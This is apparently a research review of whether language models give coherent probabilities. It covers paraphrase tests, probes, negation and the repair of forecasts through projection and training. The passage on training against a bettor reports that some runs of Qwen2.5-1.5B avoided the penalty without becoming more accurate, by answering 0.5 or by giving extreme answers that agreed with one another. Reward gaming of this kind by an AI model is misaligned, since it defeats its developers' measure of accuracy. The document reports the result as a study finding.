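For a subset of items, Potash asked every question in three wordings, which began "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". If the residuals for one item are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, their average is 0.3 and their variance is 0.04. Averaging three residuals leaves a third of the noise variance, about 0.013, so the estimated square of the persistent part is 0.3² − 0.013 = 0.077, and the persistent part is about 0.28. One item is far too few for this calculation, so the study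 averages the squares and variances over 83 checks before taking the square root. A model whose residuals scatter around zero should get a persistent part close to zero, however noisy it is.

These are the results, in log-odds:

| Model | Mean residual | Rewording noise | Persistent part (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
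| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

The mean residual is an average of absolute values and covers 90 items, each in its first wording only. The other two columns come from the smaller subset and give large deviations more weight, so DeepSeek's persistent part can exceed its mean residual. DeepSeek was almost exactly coherent on most items and consistently wrong on a few.

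GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual, 0.26, and similar rewording noise, so they would have looked equally incoherent in a test with one wording. But the estimated part of the residual that persists across wordings is 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. If those estimates are right, averaging the residuals over ten wordings would reduce the typical deviation from 0.54 to 0.20 for GLM, but only from 0.57 to 0.32 for Gemini.

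The estimates are imprecise, however. The 83 checks come from only 57 items, and the intervals for GLM and Gemini overlap between 0.10 and 0.25, so the data do not establish that the two models differ. The data also do not show that Claude Opus 5.5, with an estimate of 0.00, is more coherent than GPT-6.1 Sol. The study could detect GPT-6.1 Sol's small persistent inconsistency because that model's answers varied so little, whereas Opus could have a larger one that went undetected because its answers varied more.

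Since the study asked each wording only once, "rewording noise" includes the variation that would occur between identical requests. The three wordings are also very similar, and every conditional question used the phrase "Suppose you additionally learn, from a completely reliable check". If that phrase distorted a model's estimates, the distortion would count as persistent incoherence. Persistence across these wordings is good evidence that the incoherence isn't random noise, but weaker evidence that the model's estimates conflict under every reasonable wording.

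### Where the inconsistencies arise

The models made few mistakes on plain calculations when the prompt supplied every number. On fault-diagnosis items that used words such as "usually" instead of numbers, six of the seven models still had mean residuals of at most 0.11. The largest residuals came from verbal items about claims with several linked parts, where Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 0.64 and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 0.80.

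One such claim is that a publisher in a certain building publishes the author Corwin Ashby, whose books cover the Cold War and other subjects. The claim is a conjunction, so it can be true only if the publisher publishes Ashby. On verbal items like this one, DeepSeek's direct answers were on average 0.19 too high relative to its other answers, while Gemini's were 0.32 too low. DeepSeek's pattern resembles the human tendency to overrate conjunctions, but Gemini's is the opposite, so not all language models share that tendency.

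The Bayesian Sampler also does not easily explain why DeepSeek and Gemini deviate in opposite directions. Zhu and colleagues show that, for this rule, the direction of the average deviation depends on the underlying probabilities and not on the number of samples (N) or the strength of the prior (b). Two models with similar underlying probabilities should therefore deviate in the same direction even if their N or b differs, so DeepSeek and Gemini must differ in some other respect.

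These leans account for little of the lasting inconsistency in most models. The deviations mostly vary from item to item, with probabilities too high on some and too low on others, so subtracting a fixed amount from every answer would not remove them.

Some contradictions come from misreading a question. One item listed 300 batteries and asked how likely a randomly chosen battery would be to keep its capacity if a technician charged it slowly. DeepSeek answered 0.6735, which is the share of slowly charged batteries that kept their capacity (132 of 196). Those batteries came disproportionately from the more durable production line, so this share is too high for a randomly chosen battery. In separate conversations, DeepSeek gave the correct probabilities for each production line, which imply 0.605.

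### Inconsistency and error

Within each model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the residual was above 0.5 as when the residual was at most 0.1. This comparison is least reliable for the most coherent models, because GPT-6.1 Sol had only two residuals above 0.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had four.

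Part of this link is mechanical, as Potash notes. If the direct answer and the answer implied by the others are 0.6 apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 0.3 or more. A random slip in the direct answer also tends to increase both the residual and the error, because both are calculated from that answer. To remove this second effect, one could calculate the residual from one wording and the error from another. Any remaining correlation would show that inconsistency identifies questions that are hard for the model, not just replies that happened to go wrong.

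The Bayesian Sampler offers one reason to expect a link between coherence and accuracy beyond the mechanical part. With b = 1, increasing N from 8 to 98 reduces the deviation per surplus term from 0.10 to 0.01 and brings the estimates closer to the underlying probabilities. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* uses the model this way to explain such a link in people.

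A large residual does not show whether the direct answer or the one implied by the parts is more accurate. When the residual exceeded 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5.

### Longer reasoning

The two most coherent models reasoned the least, using about 400 and 500 tokens per answer. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the third most coherent, used about 16,900, while Grok 4.7, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used between 4,400 and 7,200. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself. Even within a single model, hard questions could cause both longer reasoning and larger residuals.

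Potash therefore compared the three wordings of the same item within each model. Answers to the wording that produced more reasoning were neither more nor less coherent, with correlations from −0.08 to 0.13 and every 95% interval including zero. Huang's study of moral dilemmas found that reasoning reduced the effects of answer format, but it compared answers with and without reasoning, whereas all seven models in Potash's comparison reasoned to some extent. The reasoning lengths also varied by chance, so deliberately changing how much a model reasons could still affect its coherence.

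## Whether the reported numbers express beliefs

Matta and colleagues point out that when a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1.2, either its credences break the rules of probability or the elicitation has distorted credences that obey them. They add that the rules still apply when the questions are asked in separate chats. Someone who is asked "Will it rain?" in one conversation and "Will it rain and be cold?" in another must still obey the conjunction rule, which means giving the second a probability no higher than the first.

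Matta and colleagues' own measure, agreement among 16 sampled answers, reflects a model's credence only if the share of answers that agree equals that credence. The sampling settings alone can make the two differ. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely words. At temperature 1, the sampler picks words with the probabilities the model computed. At 0.5, the setting Matta and colleagues used throughout, it in effect squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1.

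Suppose a model gives its leading answer to a two-step question a probability of 0.5 and gives 50 other answers 0.01 each. On the second step alone, it gives two possible answers 0.6 and 0.4. These probabilities are coherent, since the model is more confident on the easier question. But if the answers are single words, sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. This raises the 0.5 to 0.25/0.255 = 0.98 and the 0.6 to only 0.36/0.52 = 0.69, so the model now looks more confident on the harder question. It is impossible to tell from the published data how many of the violations arose this way.

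Matta and colleagues found that taking 16 samples instead of 4 increased the average difference between paraphrases from 0.438 to 0.508. They conclude that the violations are not sampling noise. That seems right, but by their own criteria sensitivity to paraphrase is a fault of the measure, so this result doesn't help much in judging whether the credences are incoherent.

### Credences that the methods distort

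Models may have credences that the available methods measure badly. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider this plausible but unproven. They set aside models' statements about their own confidence, because training makes models imitate people, who do have credences. A better argument is that credences would explain some of models' abilities. For example, a model that can navigate a simulated place through text commands and then describe it may be tracking how likely various layouts are, or it may be relying on statistical patterns in language.

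The success of probes only partly supports the argument. If a probe can distinguish true statements from false ones, the model's internal activity contains information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that desires would also contain such information if they happened to correlate with truth. And a state that marks statements as true or false need not come in degrees the way a credence does.

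Even if credences exist, every common method could miss them:

- A stated probability is one draw from several numbers the model could have written. Averaging many draws helps only if the sampling settings do not skew them, and even then nobody has explained why the average should match a credence.
- The ratio of "yes" to "yes" plus "no" leaves out replies such as "probably" and "unlikely", which also express a degree of confidence. If "yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, there is no obvious way to combine them into one number.
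- "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can produce different ratios, and choosing either as the true measure would be arbitrary.

The last problem also affects surveys of people, and averaging over wordings can reduce it. Keeling and Street mention a similar remedy but want an independent reason to think that the result would track a credence. Averaging does not remove a distortion that is the same in every wording, such as the pull toward 0.5 in the Bayesian Sampler.

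This makes the position hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any contradiction on the method unless the credence can be measured another way.

### Credences that depend on the context

A standard language model keeps no memory between chats. Its parameters are fixed, but what it computes about a bridge depends on the whole prompt. One could therefore hold that a model has a credence about the bridge only relative to a context. Dragonevskiy's theorem supports this view, since a perfect predictor of text by two authors who disagree assigns probabilities that are coherent within each author's style but not across the two.

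Some evidence from models' internal activity supports the same conclusion. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that telling a model to judge whether a statement is correct changes how its internal activity separates true statements from false ones. They also cite work by Schouten and colleagues in which adding a premise before a statement could change a probe's output for that statement.

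It is hard to decide which differences in context matter. A model could plausibly have different credences when prompts carry different information, but this is much less plausible when the prompts are paraphrases. If replacing "yes or no" with "true or false" created a new context with its own credences, answers to differently worded questions could never contradict each other, and "credence" would just be another name for the model's output.

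### Numbers as text

Skeptics argue that a language model only predicts words, so "70%" is a likely continuation of the text and expresses no belief. This would explain why stated probabilities cluster on round numbers, and it fits Goldstein's argument that choosing a likely number is a different task from estimating a chance.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a system's goal does not determine how the system achieves it. Natural selection favored humans who reproduced, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model might represent what is true because this helps it predict text. This argument shows that training on prediction doesn't rule out beliefs, but not that models have any.

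*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a study of Moore's paradox, offers the skeptics some indirect support. The paradox concerns sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which can be true but can't sensibly be asserted, because asserting something implies believing it. The study found that 12 models mostly recognized that such sentences are odd, even in new wordings. The models also accepted such a sentence far more often when its speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet.

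The researchers then asked the models what a speaker would say in various states of mind, and which states of mind could lie behind a sentence. The models' answers to the two questions did not match, and in their written reasoning they tended to apply a remembered rule about the paradox. They seem to have learned that such sentences are odd without working out what asserting something requires of a speaker. A model might also have learned when people say "I'm 70% sure" without having any such degree of confidence. But this is weak evidence about the models' own reports, because the test was about an imaginary speaker and a philosophy student could also answer from memory.

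### What a belief would have to do

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether something inside a model is enough like a belief to deserve the name:

- **Accuracy:** it mostly matches the facts on questions whose answers the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys the rules of probability, covers combinations of statements, and stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't.
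- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to produce its output.

A candidate can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. People have beliefs despite being somewhat incoherent, so a modestly incoherent model could have them too. But if the state that a researcher has identified indicates near certainty for "seven is larger than two" and serious doubt for "two is smaller than seven", there is no good answer to what the model believes about the two numbers. On this account, severe incoherence is a reason to doubt that the model has beliefs at all. This is a third possibility, besides the model having bad credences and the researcher measuring them badly.

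### Probes and the word "not"

An early attempt to find beliefs inside models used coherence as the search criterion. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned each yes/no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". They then trained a probe on the model's internal activity without telling it which answers were right. If the probe gives the two statements p and q, training minimizes the average of

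(p + q − 1)² + min(p, q)².

The first term penalizes breaches of Rule 1. A probe that always answered 0.5 would satisfy that rule, and *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) explains that the second term is meant to discourage that answer. The pair 0.5 and 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 has a penalty of 0.01. Swapping p and q doesn't change the total penalty, so the formula doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true".

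The training pushes the two outputs to add up to 1, so a sum of 1 is not evidence that the model's beliefs are coherent. The probe may not be detecting beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein note that other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, pass the same test. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that the method removes the most prominent difference within each pair, the wording, and that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

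Probes trained on labeled sentences also had trouble with negation. Azaria and Mitchell had trained such probes on true and false sentences, none of which contained a negation. Herrmann and Levinstein summarize an earlier experiment in which they added negated sentences. Accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about chance, even after the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. The method of Burns and colleagues also failed when Herrmann and Levinstein rephrased sentences with negations.

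Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures on negated statements to the models rather than to the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative sentences about six subjects and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on none of the subjects with Llama-2-7B, on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The trend suggests that more capable models represent negated statements more consistently, although beating chance is a weak test. The probes also did better on statements joined by "and" than on those joined by "or" for three subjects in Llama-3.1-8B.

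Poulis and colleagues found that the result also depends on where in the model the probe reads. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". In layers 4 to 10, these probes almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones, while in the middle layers they ranked them correctly.

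The early-layer probes behave as if they detected only whether the city and country match. Such a probe would score "Paris is not in France" as true because Paris and France match. A researcher who probed layer 7 would conclude that the model ignores "not", but would conclude the opposite from a middle layer.

Including negations in a probe's training data can remove the problem. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a probe for Qwen3-32B that was trained on statements about cities and translations, along with their negations. The probe perfectly separated true statements from false ones, among both affirmative and negated statements.

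A probe can separate true statements from false ones perfectly and still give incoherent probabilities. If it gave every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.6, its probabilities for a statement and its negation would add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

### Near coherence in twelve models

Dies and colleagues tested coherence with probes. One probe divides the probability for each statement among "true", "false" and "neither", where "neither" is for statements about invented things, such as a city called Norminsk. A second probe does the same for conditionals of the form "Given x, P". In the logic they adopted, a conditional has the same status as P unless x is false, in which case it is neither true nor false.

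Coherence then limits the numbers. For example, the conditional cannot be more likely to be true than P. The probability that the conditional is neither true nor false must be at least the probability that x is false, and at most that probability plus the probability that P is neither.

For every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs satisfied every condition exactly. The rate is low partly because the conditions often allow only a narrow range of probabilities. For example, if x is false with probability 0.02 and P is neither with probability 0.01, the conditional's probability of "neither" has to fall between 0.02 and 0.03. The outputs of two separately trained probes will seldom match that closely.

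The researchers therefore also measured how far each pair was from coherence. Each pair involves nine probabilities, three each for P, x and the conditional, and the distance is the root-mean-square change that would make them coherent. The median distance was 0.015 for statements about cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings. Because this measure averages over nine numbers, it can make large errors look small. For example, a distance of 0.062 could mean that two of the probabilities must change by 0.13 each and the other seven not at all.

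The short distances may also reflect the training labels more than the models' beliefs. Dies and colleagues labeled the training conditionals by applying their logic to the known status of each part. A probe that reproduced these labels with complete certainty would be exactly coherent, whatever the model believed. The distances were shortest for cities, the most clear-cut subject, as one would expect if they mainly reflected how well the probes had learned the labels. The researchers describe the probe's outputs as estimates, not direct observations of a model's credences.

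### Stability under challenge

Dies and colleagues use these conditional probabilities to measure how firmly a belief fits with a model's other beliefs. They pair each statement that the probe classifies as a belief with every other statement that the model does not disbelieve. The belief's stability is the share of those pairings in which its probability stays above a threshold, which is the lowest probability of "true" among all the model's beliefs. The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings.

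Most of these statements are unrelated. Surat's location is no evidence about Oslo's, so a coherent reasoner should not become less sure about Oslo after reading "Given that Surat is in India". If the probe's output falls anyway, that looks more like an effect of syntax than a revised belief. Some of the fall may come from the measure itself, because a conditional "Given that x, P" counts as "neither" when x is false. Any doubt about x therefore lowers the probability that the conditional is true, even if x is irrelevant to P.

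Stability modestly predicted how models behaved. The researchers matched beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability and asked the model whether each was true. They then challenged its answer three times, as a user who disagreed might. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the median difference was only 1 to 3 percentage points per challenge, and the 95% interval included zero in 24 of the combinations.

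This suggests that the probes detect information about a model's later answers that the probability of a single statement does not capture. The result does not yet meet the standard of use. To test for use, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest altering the internal activity that supposedly represents a belief and checking whether the model's answers change as expected if it does.

### What forecasting models represent

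In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast events from news articles. They trained a probe to predict from the model's internal activity whether the model's answer would be correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. For instance, when the model stated a probability of about 0.93, it was right only 70% of the time.

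But the probe was no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a right answer and a wrong one, both the probe and the stated probability favored the right answer about 76% of the time. The probe was better calibrated because it had learned from outcomes, and using the same outcomes to adjust the stated probabilities might have worked just as well. In a separate test on math problems, with a model whose training had already rewarded calibration, adjusted stated probabilities were slightly better calibrated than a probe.

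Another model, GLM-4.5-Air, provides better evidence of unstated knowledge. The probe favored the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the stated probability. The probe kept a similar advantage when the researchers excluded replies in which the model wrote down a probability while reasoning.

Such knowledge need not be a credence. Eternis-Forecaster was right about 90% of the time when the articles in its prompt mentioned the answer and about 30% of the time when they did not. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well just by detecting whether the articles mentioned the answer, without measuring the model's confidence.

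Sarfati and colleagues also removed one article at a time from the prompt. In 460 cases this moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of those the written reasoning did not change beyond its normal variation. Even in these 107 cases, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated probability 79% of the time. Some of these movements may be due to chance, because each stated probability averaged only three replies. Still, the result counts against the view that models simply make up a number to suit the reasoning they have just written.

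A larger version of the model gave nearly the same confidence whether it reasoned first or answered immediately, with a correlation of 0.90 across questions. The prompt therefore largely determined the number before any reasoning began, as one would expect if a model has a degree of belief relative to its context. These experiments did not negate or reword the questions, so they don't show whether a different prompt would have produced the same number.

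### Probes as another form of elicitation

A probe avoids some problems of asking the model directly, such as a bias toward "yes" or a preference for round numbers. But its output depends on the layer, the training sentences, the labels and any instruction in the prompt. Dies and colleagues found that it can also depend on the order of the two parts of a conjunction. Probing is still a method of elicitation, so neither coherent probe outputs nor incoherent answers settle whether a model has coherent credences.

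The probes do show that models contain a good deal of information about what is true. When Bao and colleagues replaced the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, the probes ranked a true statement above a false one only 50% to 58% of the time, compared with 100% in the trained model. This makes it hard to maintain that a model's answers reflect only the habits of written language, but it leaves open whether the information amounts to a stable degree of belief.

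None of these studies compared the two kinds of measurement on the same statements, which would help. A researcher could find pairs of a statement and its negation whose stated probabilities add up to about 1.1 in every wording, and then use a probe on both statements in each pair. The researcher would have to choose the layer in advance and train the probe without forcing its probabilities for each pair to add up to 1. If they added up to 1 anyway and stayed the same across wordings, the fault would probably lie in how the model turns its estimate into a number. If they also added up to 1.1, the contradiction would be more likely to lie in the estimate itself.

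## Attempts to make the probabilities coherent

Researchers have tried to make models' probabilities coherent by adjusting the answers afterward and by training models to give coherent ones. If incoherent answers contain errors, removing the incoherence should make them more accurate. An improvement would show that the answers did contain errors, but those errors could come from how the probabilities were elicited as well as from the model's estimates.

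### What projection guarantees

Projection replaces incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent ones. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to an event and 0.6 to its negation. The nearest pair that adds up to 1 is 0.5 and 0.5. If the event happens, the original answers have squared errors of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, for a total of 0.52. The projected answers have squared errors of 0.25 each, for a total of 0.50. The totals are the same if the event doesn't happen.

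Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better in every outcome, and that no other forecasts can do the same to a coherent set. For squared errors, the proof is geometric. A set of forecasts is a point in space, with one dimension per statement. Each possible outcome is also a point, with 1 for every true statement and 0 for every false one, and the coherent sets are the weighted averages of these outcomes. The line from an incoherent point to the nearest coherent point forms an angle of at least 90 degrees with the line from there to any outcome, because otherwise a nearer coherent point would exist. The incoherent point is therefore farther from every outcome than the nearest coherent point is, so its total squared error, which equals the squared distance to the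 outcome, is larger.

The theorem also covers other continuous scoring rules, provided they are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting their actual credences. Which coherent set counts as nearest depends on the rule, and making the numbers add up in some other way carries no guarantee. In one of Kotawala's examples, three models each gave a probability to a different answer to which country would come top in the 2026 International Physics Olympiad. The probabilities were 0.24, 0.42 and 0.73, which add up to 1.39. Projection for squared error subtracts 0.13 from each, leaving 0.11, 0.29 and 0.60. Dividing each by 1.39, a more familiar fix, gives 0.17, 0.30 and 0.53. If the favorite wins, projection reduces the total squared error from 0.307 to 0.256, but division raises it to 0.347. (Division does better than projection if either of the others wins.)

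The guarantee applies only to the total, so an individual answer can get worse. In the example with 0.6 and 0.6, if the event happens, projection raises the squared error of the answer about the event from 0.16 to 0.25 and lowers that of the answer about its negation from 0.36 to 0.25. Someone who had asked only about the event would have been better off with the original answer. The two numbers alone don't show which answer to trust, since keeping either one at 0.6 and changing the other to 0.4 would also have been coherent.

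The guaranteed gain is often small, like the 0.0025 per question in the earlier example of 0.6 and 0.5. For a statement and its negation, the gain is the same whether the statement is true or false, so projection would improve the total even if the model's probabilities were random. A better total is therefore not evidence that the model had information missing from its answers. Checking whether the answers to the original questions improve is more informative, because that depends on whether the answers to the related questions contain useful information.

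Dragonevskiy shows that projecting the probabilities onto the set of assignments that satisfy only some of the coherence rules, such as those for negation and paraphrase, still lowers the total squared error in every outcome. This is useful because full coherence is hard to compute.

### Repairing forecasts with related questions

Paleka and colleagues built a system called ArbitrageForecaster that repairs one forecast at a time. It generates a question related to the original, such as its negation, and gets the underlying model's answer to each separately. It then treats the two answers as prices, finds the coherent prices to which a bettor would move them, and returns the price for the original question. For negation, the result is the log-odds average of the answer to the question and the answer implied by the negation. For example, if the model gives 0.8 to the question and 0.4 to its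 negation, which implies 0.6, the system returns 0.71. This is also a projection, but for a logarithmic score instead of squared error.

The repaired forecasts can still be inconsistent. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. The system gives about 0.55 to the question but about 0.65 to the first paraphrase, because it compares the first paraphrase with the second. Applying the system to its own output reduces the difference but quickly becomes expensive. One round with all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, or about $0.02 with GPT-4o mini, while four rounds would cost about $2,500 per question.

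Paleka and colleagues therefore tried only a few checks, with GPT-4o mini as the underlying model. This table shows the average arbitrage profit on some of the checks and the Brier score, both for the news questions. Lower is better in every column:

| Repair | Negation | Paraphrase | And | Conditional | All ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.062 | 0.030 | 0.185 |
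| Negation, one round | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.019 | 0.085 | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Negation, four rounds | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.131 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, four rounds | 0.024 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.071 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase, four rounds | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence, four times | 0.025 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Every repair improved results on the checks it used. But four rounds of negation repair doubled the profit on the conditional check and made the forecasts less coherent overall. Repair using paraphrase and expected evidence improved the Brier score, but repair using negation worsened it. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy or results on checks it doesn't use.

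The worse score after negation repair is consistent with the theorem because it counts only the original questions. It suggests that GPT-4o mini's answers to the negated questions were much less accurate. The Brier score of a plain average of two answers is never worse than the average of their scores. The original answers scored 0.185 and the repaired ones 0.204, so if the repair had been a plain average, the answers implied by the negated questions would have scored at least 0.223. The repair averages log-odds instead, so this bound is approximate. Answers to a paraphrase are closer in quality to the original answers, and averaging two answers of similar quality usually helps.

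Negation repair may also have moved many forecasts toward 50%. It worsened results on all three checks that a forecaster who always says 50% would fail. Such a forecaster has a Brier score of 0.25. The published averages are not enough to confirm that the forecasts moved this way.

Dragonevskiy found the opposite pattern in another small model. The experiment projected the model's answer-token probabilities for 206 pairs of questions about real facts and counted how often each answer was on the right side of 50%. Making the probabilities consistent under negation raised this accuracy from 53% to 61%, while forcing a statement to have the same probability in two question formats lowered it from 50% to 47%. The effect therefore depends on which of a particular model's answers are worse, and there is no general rule that paraphrases help and negations hurt.

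Projection can lower accuracy, measured as the share of answers on the right side of 50%, even though it cannot raise the total squared error. Suppose a true statement gets 0.55 in one format and 0.25 in the other. Projection makes both 0.40, which lowers the total squared error from 0.765 to 0.72. But accuracy drops from one correct answer out of two to none, because both probabilities are now below 50%.

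### Repairing forecasts by judgment

FutureSearch had better results with a different kind of repair, in which its reviewing model revised the forecasts. FutureSearch scored the revised forecasts on the same 1,430 questions. To avoid using later information, the model worked through the questions in order of forecast date and compared each forecast only with questions the agent could already have seen.

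The Brier scores of all nine agents improved, four of them significantly:

| Agent | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0031 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0027 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0026 |
| GPT-5.5, different software | 0.0017 |
| The other five | 0.0003 to 0.0014 |

These gains are small, but 0.003 is about the gap between the agents in second and fourth place. Among the forecasts that the reviewer changed, the average gain was 0.0048. The average over all forecasts was roughly a third of that, which suggests that the reviewer changed about a third of them. The nine improvements are not independent confirmations, because the agents answered the same questions and the same procedure revised all their forecasts.

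The two methods differ mainly in how they choose which forecast to change. ArbitrageForecaster applies a fixed formula and gives the answer to a badly worded negation as much weight as the answer to the original question. FutureSearch's reviewer can judge which of two conflicting forecasts is less plausible. In the earlier example about Russia and Austria, FutureSearch would raise the 8% slightly and lower the 7% a lot. A projection would leave both unchanged because they break no rule of probability. FutureSearch tested frontier agents that search for evidence, whereas Paleka and colleagues tested a small model from 2024.

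The reviewer uses its own knowledge, so the improvement is weak evidence that incoherence caused the errors. FutureSearch also found that the reviewer helped less consistent agents more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 between how far it moved an agent's forecasts and how much their accuracy improved. Part of this correlation is expected, because if the average revision helps, agents whose forecasts are revised more will gain more.

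### Training against a bettor

Training could remove the causes of incoherence instead of correcting each answer. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to answer yes/no questions about facts. In half of the runs, the training included a penalty equal to the profit a bettor could make from inconsistencies between the model's probabilities for a statement and its negation, and between its probabilities for the same question in different formats, measured as in the earlier experiment. Before training, the median profit on negation was 0.237, so the probabilities of a statement and its negation typically added up to about 0.47 more or less than 1.

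The penalty cut the median to 0.003 on statements outside the training data. But in two of the four runs, the model then did no better than chance on questions about chains of comparisons, such as whether A is taller than C if A is taller than B and B is taller than C. Dragonevskiy found that the model had avoided the penalty without becoming more accurate, either by answering 0.5 to everything or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. One of the other two runs, by contrast, reached 86% accuracy on facts and 98% on chains.

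A second experiment added a calibration term, the squared difference between the model's probability and 1 for statements known to be true, or 0 for those known to be false. Statements about invented characters had no target, since the honest answer to many of them is about 0.5. This table compares the results. The third column comes from the four runs of the first experiment, and the second and fourth from ten runs each in the second experiment:

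| | Before training | Facts only | Facts and bettor | Facts, bettor and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.003 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit across formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55% | 83% | 79% | 85% |
| Accuracy on chains | 73% | 94% | 70% | 91% |

Eight of the ten runs with the calibration term met the stability standard that Dragonevskiy had set in advance, and one of the other two missed it by one percentage point. The calibration term may not be the only cause, because the second experiment also reduced the weight of the bettor's penalty from 1 to 0.3 and kept the best of several saved versions of each model. The lower weight was apparently not essential, since four further runs with the weight back at 1 averaged 95% on chains. But those runs also kept the best saved versions, which may have helped to avoid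 the bad runs.

These results show that a model can become much more coherent without becoming less accurate. The difference between 85% and 83% is smaller than the usual variation between runs, so it isn't evidence that coherence improved accuracy. Training on facts alone raised accuracy by 28 points and left the model slightly less coherent than before. However, Dragonevskiy measured accuracy and not Brier scores, so an improvement in the probabilities themselves could have gone unnoticed.

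### Which part of the training did what

To separate the effects of the two terms, Dragonevskiy trained the model with the calibration term but no bettor. The median profit on negation was 0.118, down from 0.282 after training on facts alone, because the calibration targets obey Rule 1, so if a statement's target is 1, its negation's target is 0. Adding the bettor reduced the profit further, to 0.0015. Across formats, calibration alone didn't help (0.137, compared with 0.116), and the whole improvement to 0.041 came from adding the bettor.

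The bettor in these runs used a formula that specified which statements were related. In another experiment, a small neural network had to find the profitable bets itself, choosing among four real pairs and four false ones, such as a statement and the negation of an unrelated statement. It learned to place 75% of its stakes on real pairs. The models trained against it became about as coherent as those trained against the formula, but their accuracy on chains was lower, at about 74%.

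Some of the coherence carried over to new material. The trained model was not measurably more coherent on conjunctions than the untrained one, as Dragonevskiy had predicted for rules that connect three statements. But the average profit on chains of comparisons fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, and this kind of transfer appeared in all ten runs. The amounts are tiny because the model was already almost coherent on chains before training.

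Phi-3.5-mini, a model from another family, provided a better test of whether training had taught only a particular wording. Dragonevskiy trained it on negations in one Russian wording ("it is not the case that") and tested it on another ("it is false that"). The median profit on the new wording was 0.005, compared with 0.126 without the bettor, so the model had learned something general about negation. It had also learned something specific to the trained wording, where the median profit was below 0.00001.

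The method was less stable in Qwen2.5-7B. The median profit on negation fell from 0.118 to zero, and the profit across formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030, but one of the four runs lost nearly all its accuracy on facts, scoring 51%, and another narrowly missed the stability standard. Halving the weight of the bettor's penalty prevented this in two further runs, as did raising the weight of the calibration term from 0.5 to 0.8 in two others, but two runs are weak evidence for either remedy.

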